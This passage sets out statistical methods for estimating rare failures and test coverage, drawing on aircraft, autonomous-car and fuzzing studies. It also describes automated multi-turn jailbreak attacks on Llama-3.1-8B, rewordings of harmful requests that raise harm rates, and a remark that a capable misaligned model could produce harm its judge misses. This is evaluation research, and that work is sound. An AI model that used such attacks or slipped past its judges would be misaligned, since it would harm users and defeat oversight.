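In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied subset simulation to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, attacked Llama-3.1-8B over 20 turns, revising its request each time. A third model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the responses.

The method's distance to failure comes from the judge's activations. It finds the direction in which they vary most and scores each response by its position along that direction. A high score doesn't always mean a jailbreak, so the method corrects the result using labelled examples:

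P(jailbreak) = P(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring responses that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the estimates could be off by more than 2.6%.

The failures were also rare mainly because Wang and colleagues assumed that few users were attackers. They multiplied the attacks' success rate, which was 5% to 25%, by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000. With that share, a success rate of 10% gives a D of 10,000, but about 900 attacks would be enough to measure the success rate with a relative error of 10%. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about jailbreaks that attackers themselves rarely achieve. The correction also depended on the kind of attack.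 On a second kind, the error was about 42% with the original correction and 2.9% after the researchers recalculated the correction from new labelled examples.

### No natural distance to failure

The distance between two aircraft measures how close they came to colliding, but a refusal has no obvious measure of how close the model came to complying. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, deleting important data. It is clear afterwards whether the agent deleted the data, but if it didn't, there is no natural score for how close it came.

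The ideal score would be the chance of eventual failure given the text so far. Calculating it exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. Before the first token, this score equals the probability the tester is trying to find.

Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use activations as a substitute. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a step that the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command. The score can also be high for harmless runs, but this only wastes samples. It is more dangerous for the score to be low for some kinds of failure, because the altered copy may then miss them, just as the aircraft proposal drew only left-side crossings.

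### When false alarms outnumber failures

A monitor that checks the distance between two aircraft applies an exact rule, but a judge of text makes mistakes. If it catches a share r of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, the share it flags is

rp + f(1 − p)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which both p and f are 0.1%, so about half of the flagged items are false alarms. With the same judge and a D of 10 million, a billion responses would contain 100 real failures and about a million false alarms. The observed D would be about 1,000, and it would hardly change if the developers removed the failure.

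Most flagged cases can be false alarms even when errors are much more common than the rare failures discussed here. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models as citation checkers. If 2% of citations were bad, about 24 of every 25 citations that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms.

Judges also miss real failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge caught only about 20% of the defects in conversations with agents that handle transactions. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of conversations and raises no false alarms, the true share is about 50%. The estimate of D is then five times too high, a much smaller error than in the earlier example, where false alarms made it 10,000 times too low.

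A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, recovers p from the flagged share:

p = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

This correction works only if testers know f very precisely. If f is 0.1%, with an uncertainty of a tenth of that value, the corrected p is uncertain by about 0.01%, which is enough to hide any failure with a D above 10,000. Importance sampling doesn't solve the problem, because it estimates the share of responses that the judge would flag, including false alarms. Angell and colleagues add that a misaligned model that is capable enough could produce harmful responses that the judge doesn't recognize.

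### When the prompts change after release

Small changes in a prompt's wording can make a failure far more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in eight million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewording. The first figure is a rough estimate from weighted samples. However, direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful responses sooner.

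A small shift in what users ask can therefore raise p far above its value in the original test. Suppose D is 10 million before release, and then one query in 10,000 changes to a wording that fails 1% of the time. That adds one in a million to p, and D falls to about 900,000.

Using recent prompts from real users should reduce this error. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares rates of misbehaviour predicted by simulations based on production data with the actual rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Across 60 combinations of release and type of misbehaviour, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even with a correlation this high, individual predictions can have large errors when the rates cover a wide range.

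The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed between releases. In 8 of the 11 cases where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the previous release's rate was. The same was true in only 3 of the 9 cases where the rate had changed less.

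## What does a test result say about coverage?

Test reports often give a single coverage figure, such as 95%, but "coverage" can mean three different things. Situation coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the test exercised. Type coverage is the share of the system's failure types that the test found. Probability coverage is the share of the total failure probability that comes from the types the test found.

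A test can score high on one measure and low on another. Suppose testers divide two-aircraft encounters into 100 cells, using four approach directions, five speed bands and five bands of height difference. Unknown to them, the avoidance system has ten failure types. A head-on failure has a probability of one in 50, and each of the other nine has a probability of one in a million. One team makes 10,000 random runs. Another makes 200 runs in 20 cells that experts consider dangerous. The results might be:

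| Test | Situation coverage | Type coverage | Probability coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random runs | 95% | 10% (head-on only) | 99.96% |
| 200 expert-chosen runs | 20% | 90% (all but head-on) | 0.04% |

The random runs' probability coverage is so high because the head-on failure accounts for nearly all the failure probability. Once developers repair it, only the nine rare types remain. The random runs found none of them, so their probability coverage of the repaired system is zero.

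Testers can calculate situation coverage exactly because they define the cells themselves. The other two measures depend on failures that the test missed, so testers can only estimate them.

### What it means to fill a cell

*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) describes a courier robot that leaves the road to avoid a pile-up, expecting to stop on the grass, but the grass is covered in snow and the robot skids towards a group of children. If its developers never thought of snow, neither the code nor the written requirements mention it. Testing every line and every requirement would then miss the problem, while a list of ground conditions might reveal it.

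Counting a cell as covered after one run assumes that the system behaves the same way throughout the cell, which Alexander and colleagues call the uniformity hypothesis. The earlier system that fails only at approach angles between 88 and 90 degrees would violate it. If a cell includes all angles from 60 to 120 degrees, one run at a random angle fills the cell but has only a 1 in 30 chance of showing the failure. Alexander and colleagues argue that a coverage measure is convincing only if there is reason to believe the hypothesis is nearly true. They also warn that a program could fill every cell with tests that hardly challenge the robot, and advise against relying on situation coverage alone.

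### Does filling more cells find more faults?

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) compared coverage-guided testing with random testing. The simulated car had to reach a target on a small road network without hitting anything, leaving the road or straying into the other lane. Each map was classified by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. Each distance had six levels, which gave 216 possible combinations, or cells.

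The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 random maps and simulated a map only if its cell was still empty. The random method had the same computing time and simulated every map it generated. Both methods ran each map seven times, each time with a different seeded fault, which is a defect put into the software on purpose. One fault halved the distance at which the car could see road markings, and another made it stop steering towards its next waypoint while overtaking. These are the averages over five repetitions:

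| | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps simulated | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells filled | 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |

The coverage-guided method filled more than twice as many cells as random testing but found no additional faults. Its maps revealed the same faults slightly more often, especially two that affect overtaking. The share of runs that revealed these two was 16 percentage points higher than with random testing, compared with 3 to 6 points for the other five. The increase was probably larger for the overtaking faults because some cells require a long route, which gives the car more chances to overtake.

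In another experiment, Hawkins and Alexander varied the effort so that situation coverage ranged from about 38% to 68%. Coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in the share of runs that found a fault (r² = 0.168).

This result is weak evidence about rare failures. The researchers had built 20 faults but used seven that were fairly easy to trigger, because the car had accidents in about a third of runs even without a seeded fault. Their program counted a fault as found if its code ran and the car had an accident in the same run, whatever caused the accident. Even a harmless fault would have counted as found in about a third of the runs that executed its code, and almost certainly at least once over 170 maps. Both methods were therefore very likely to "find" all seven faults.

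Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, made a similar comparison in the CARLA simulator. A car with a single camera met another vehicle at a T-junction, in one of 12 combinations of routes. Eight weather and road conditions had six levels each, which makes about 20 million possible situations. No test could fill that many cells, so the coverage-based generator favoured the levels of each condition that it had used least. The researchers made 100 runs with each method for each fault:

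| Seeded fault | Crashes, random | Crashes, coverage-based |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Car must be 95% sure before it recognizes a vehicle | 69 | 58 |
| Car ignores vehicles away from the centre of the image | 54 | 51 |
| Car brakes only when the other vehicle is very close | 40 | 37 |

Random testing produced more crashes with every fault, but even the largest gap, 69 against 58, could plausibly be chance. According to Tahir and Alexander, the coverage-based method has a different advantage because spreading runs evenly gives a more reliable crash rate for each combination of routes. The benefit is small here because each combination gets only about eight runs. If four of the eight end in a crash, the exact 95% interval for the crash rate is 16% to 84%.

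Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that these faults were too easy to find, so they made them milder. For example, the car normally recognized a vehicle at 70% confidence, and they raised this threshold to 80% instead of 95%. They expected the coverage-based method to do better, but random testing still did better overall. With one of the milder faults, the coverage-based runs had 27 failures, fewer than with no seeded fault, so random variation probably hid any effect of that fault. A mild fault also isn't necessarily a rare one. To test whether situation coverage helps with rare failures, a study would need to seed faults with known, low failure probabilities, and none of these three did.

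### Full coverage with 4% of the runs

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System*, achieved 100% coverage of a scenario in which another car cuts in ahead. They divided its relative speed, its distance and the duration of the manoeuvre into a grid of 11,776 points, then selected 482 points to test. Each tested point also "covers" the points within a certain radius. The radius is smaller for dangerous or common scenarios, so the tests are denser there. The researchers compared four methods with 482 tests each, and also measured how accurately each located the boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios:

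| Method | Grid points covered | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|
| Full-coverage method | 100% | 8% |
| Combinatorial testing | 86.5% | 14% |
| Random sampling | 84.3% | 19% |
| Importance sampling | 72.0% | 7% |

Importance sampling had the lowest coverage but located the boundary most accurately, because it concentrated on dangerous scenarios.

The 100% figure depends on the choice of radius. The method tested only 4% of the grid points, so each test stands for at least 24 points on average. Min and colleagues estimated the danger of each scenario with a model of a human driver, so the tests are sparsest where such a driver would be safe. An automated car with an unusual defect might fail there, at points that count as covered but that nobody has tested.

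### How to test a test

Alexander and colleagues suggested seeding faults to evaluate a coverage measure. The same approach can show how well any search method finds rare failures, if the seeded faults have known failure probabilities that span a wide range.

Testers can set these probabilities through the fault's trigger. In the aircraft test, a fault might make the software steer towards the other aircraft only when the approach angle, closing speed and height difference each fall within a chosen tenth of their range. If the generator draws all three uniformly and independently, and every triggered run ends in a near-collision, p is one in 1,000. Narrowing the angle to a hundredth of its range lowers p to one in 10,000. Testers can check how often the trigger occurs by drawing a few million settings without simulating them, which takes little computation. They can then simulate a few hundred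 triggered settings to see how often the fault causes a failure.

The random-search baseline is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which needs no simulation. Suppose testers seed 20 faults in each of five bands of difficulty. They test one fault at a time with a guided search of 10,000 runs, which makes a million runs in all. The results might look like this:

| 1/p | Random, 1,000 runs | Random, 10,000 runs | Random, 100,000 runs | Guided, 10,000 runs |
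|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 63% | 100% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 0% |

Guided search found 59 of the 100 faults, and random search with the same budget would find about 55. These totals are similar, but guided search found 8 of the faults with a 1/p of 100,000, where random search would find about 2. It also missed 4 faults in the two easiest bands that random search would almost certainly have found. The testers should examine those four first, because they may share a feature that isn't included in the search's score. In the middle band, guided search found 15 of 20 faults, compared with 63% for random search. This difference could be chance, since the exact 95% interval for 15 out of 20 is 51% to 91%.

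Repeating the guided search with several budgets gives a curve for each band. If the budget axis is logarithmic, the random-search curves all have nearly the same S shape, and each tenfold increase in 1/p shifts the curve right by a factor of ten. Where the guided curve rises earlier than the random one, the horizontal gap shows how many runs the guided search saves. If the guided curve levels off below 100%, more runs probably won't find the remaining faults.

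Testers can avoid counting unrelated accidents by rerunning each failing setting with the same random seed and the fault switched off. If the simulator is repeatable and the failure disappears, the fault caused it. The faults should also vary in kind, with some producing near-misses that improve the score and others giving no warning.

### Estimating the failures that a test missed

Testers can use seeded faults to measure how good a search method is. To estimate what a particular test missed in the real system, they can count the failure types that appeared exactly once. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, and Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes.

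Suppose each failing run belongs to one type, and type i has probability pᵢ. The chance that type i stays unseen in N independent runs is (1 − pᵢ)^N. The missing mass is the total probability of all the unseen types, and its average is

E[missing mass] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N

The chance that type i appears exactly once is N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1), because its single appearance could come in any of the N runs. If f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once, then

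E[f₁] / N = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − pᵢ) in each term. This factor is close to 1 for rare types, and common types contribute almost nothing to either sum. Therefore

missing mass ≈ f₁ / N

In the earlier test of 10,000 runs, only the overtaking failure appeared exactly once, so the missing mass, or the chance that the next run produces a new failure type, is about 1/10,000. The average wait for a new type is about 10,000 runs. Applying the same formula to the 221 failing runs alone gives a probability coverage of 1 − 1/221, or 99.5%.

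Like the overtaking failure's D, the missing-mass estimate is based on a single event. Without that event, the estimate would have been zero, no matter how many types remained unseen.

A larger test shows how far type coverage and probability coverage can differ. Suppose 100,000 runs produce 2,000 failures of 30 types, of which 8 appear once and 4 appear twice. The missing mass is about 8 in 100,000, and probability coverage is 1 − 8/2,000, or 99.6%. *STADS* also describes an estimate of the smallest likely number of unseen types, called Chao1. If f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice, it is

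f₁² / (2f₂) = 64 / 8 = 8

This means there are at least 38 types, so type coverage is at most about 79%. It could be much lower, because the same missing mass could come from 8 types that each have a probability of one in 100,000 or from 800 types that each have a probability of one in ten million.

### Good–Turing in software fuzzing

Fuzzing researchers use the estimate even when a fuzzer has found no bugs. *STADS* sorts inputs into types by the path they take through the program and whether they expose an error. The first error would therefore be a new type, even on a path already seen, so the chance of finding an error is at most the chance of finding a new type. If ten million random inputs produce no errors and 50 paths appear exactly once, the chance that the next input exposes an error is at most about one in 200,000.

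The estimate can be much too high when one run reveals many new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which a program's 100th run enters a long, rarely used branch. The number of program elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so f₁/N becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. There are 3, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. The same correction would help in a safety test where one run can show several failure types.

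Good–Turing also assumes that each type's probability stays the same throughout the test. A generator can produce dangerous encounters more often than real traffic does, as long as its probabilities stay fixed, but the missing mass then applies to that generator and not to real traffic. A guided search breaks this assumption. Suppose a genetic algorithm finds one overtaking failure and generates 50 variations of it. That type has now been seen more than once, so f₁ falls from 1 to 0 and the estimated missing mass falls to zero, although the variations provide no information about other failures.

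In an example from *STADS*, a guided fuzzer had covered 70.5% of an image library's code after ten minutes. The statistical forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%, but actual coverage was 83.3% because the fuzzer's adaptive search had suddenly reached new parts of the program. Böhme and colleagues found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk of a guided campaign. A tester who relied on them might stop too early, when bringing the risk down to the allowed level would take orders of magnitude more testing.

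Testers can avoid the problem with a fresh batch of random runs. After the guided search, they freeze the list of failure types found so far, then count how many of the new runs show a failure that isn't on it. The share of such runs is an unbiased estimate of the missing mass. If none of 30,000 runs shows a new type, then by the rule of three the missing mass is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

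### A game model that passed its random checks

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that random checks can mislead when the system is used on a different distribution from the one tested. A language model wrote the rules of a board game as a program, which a planner used to look ahead and choose its moves. The program passed the check if it reproduced every move in about 40 random games.

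The game resembles chess on a five-by-five board. If both sides' generals survive for 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This tie-break decided 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%), but about half of the games between competent planners. Its difficulty degree is therefore about 40 in random play and 2 in competent play.

The chance that 40 random games all miss the rule is

(1 − 0.0253)^40 ≈ 36%

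and 117 games would be needed to reduce it to 5%. Aguilar Martín had the language model write the program 20 times from instructions that left out the tie-break. Nine programs passed the check, and none of their samples contained a game that the rule had decided. Ten other samples did contain one, and all ten of those programs failed. The remaining program failed because of other mistakes.

Aguilar Martín measured how much the missing rule affects play by giving one planner a hand-written program without it and playing 2,400 games against a planner with the full rules. The planner without the rule scored 40.4%, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the full rules. A program without the rule can still be right about more than 98% of the positions that its planner considers.

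In a second game, built to make the problem as severe as possible, a faulty program passed a check of 2,000 random games with no errors in 8,156 comparisons, but then lost every real game. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a trusted planner revealed four errors, enough to reject the program. This worked because the planner always reached the part of the game where the program was wrong. A safety tester could add runs that follow the system's real use, though one run will rarely be enough when the failure is also rare in real use.

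### What a test report should state

A reader can't reconstruct the three kinds of coverage from a single percentage. For the two-aircraft test, a useful report might contain:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Sampling distribution | Angles and speeds from traffic records, with the ranges and run length |
| Situations exercised | 95 of 100 cells, with a list of the five empty ones and the number of runs in each of the others |
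| Independent random runs | 10,000 |
| Failure types and how testers grouped them | By approach direction: head-on 200, left-side 20, overtaking 1 |
| Failures sought but not seen | Descent from above, 0 in 10,000 |
| Estimated missing mass | About 1 in 10,000, based on one type seen once |
| Guided runs, listed separately | 5,000 runs, the score used, and any further failure types |
| Seeded faults found | The share in each band of difficulty, with the number of faults and the budget |

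The individual counts matter more than the summary figures, because a reader can use them to recalculate the confidence intervals, merge failure types or remove a failure that developers have since repaired. Listing the empty cells lets someone who knows the airspace judge whether they matter. If all five empty cells involve fast aircraft descending from above, for example, 95% situation coverage provides very little information about the failure that the developers believe they have fixed.
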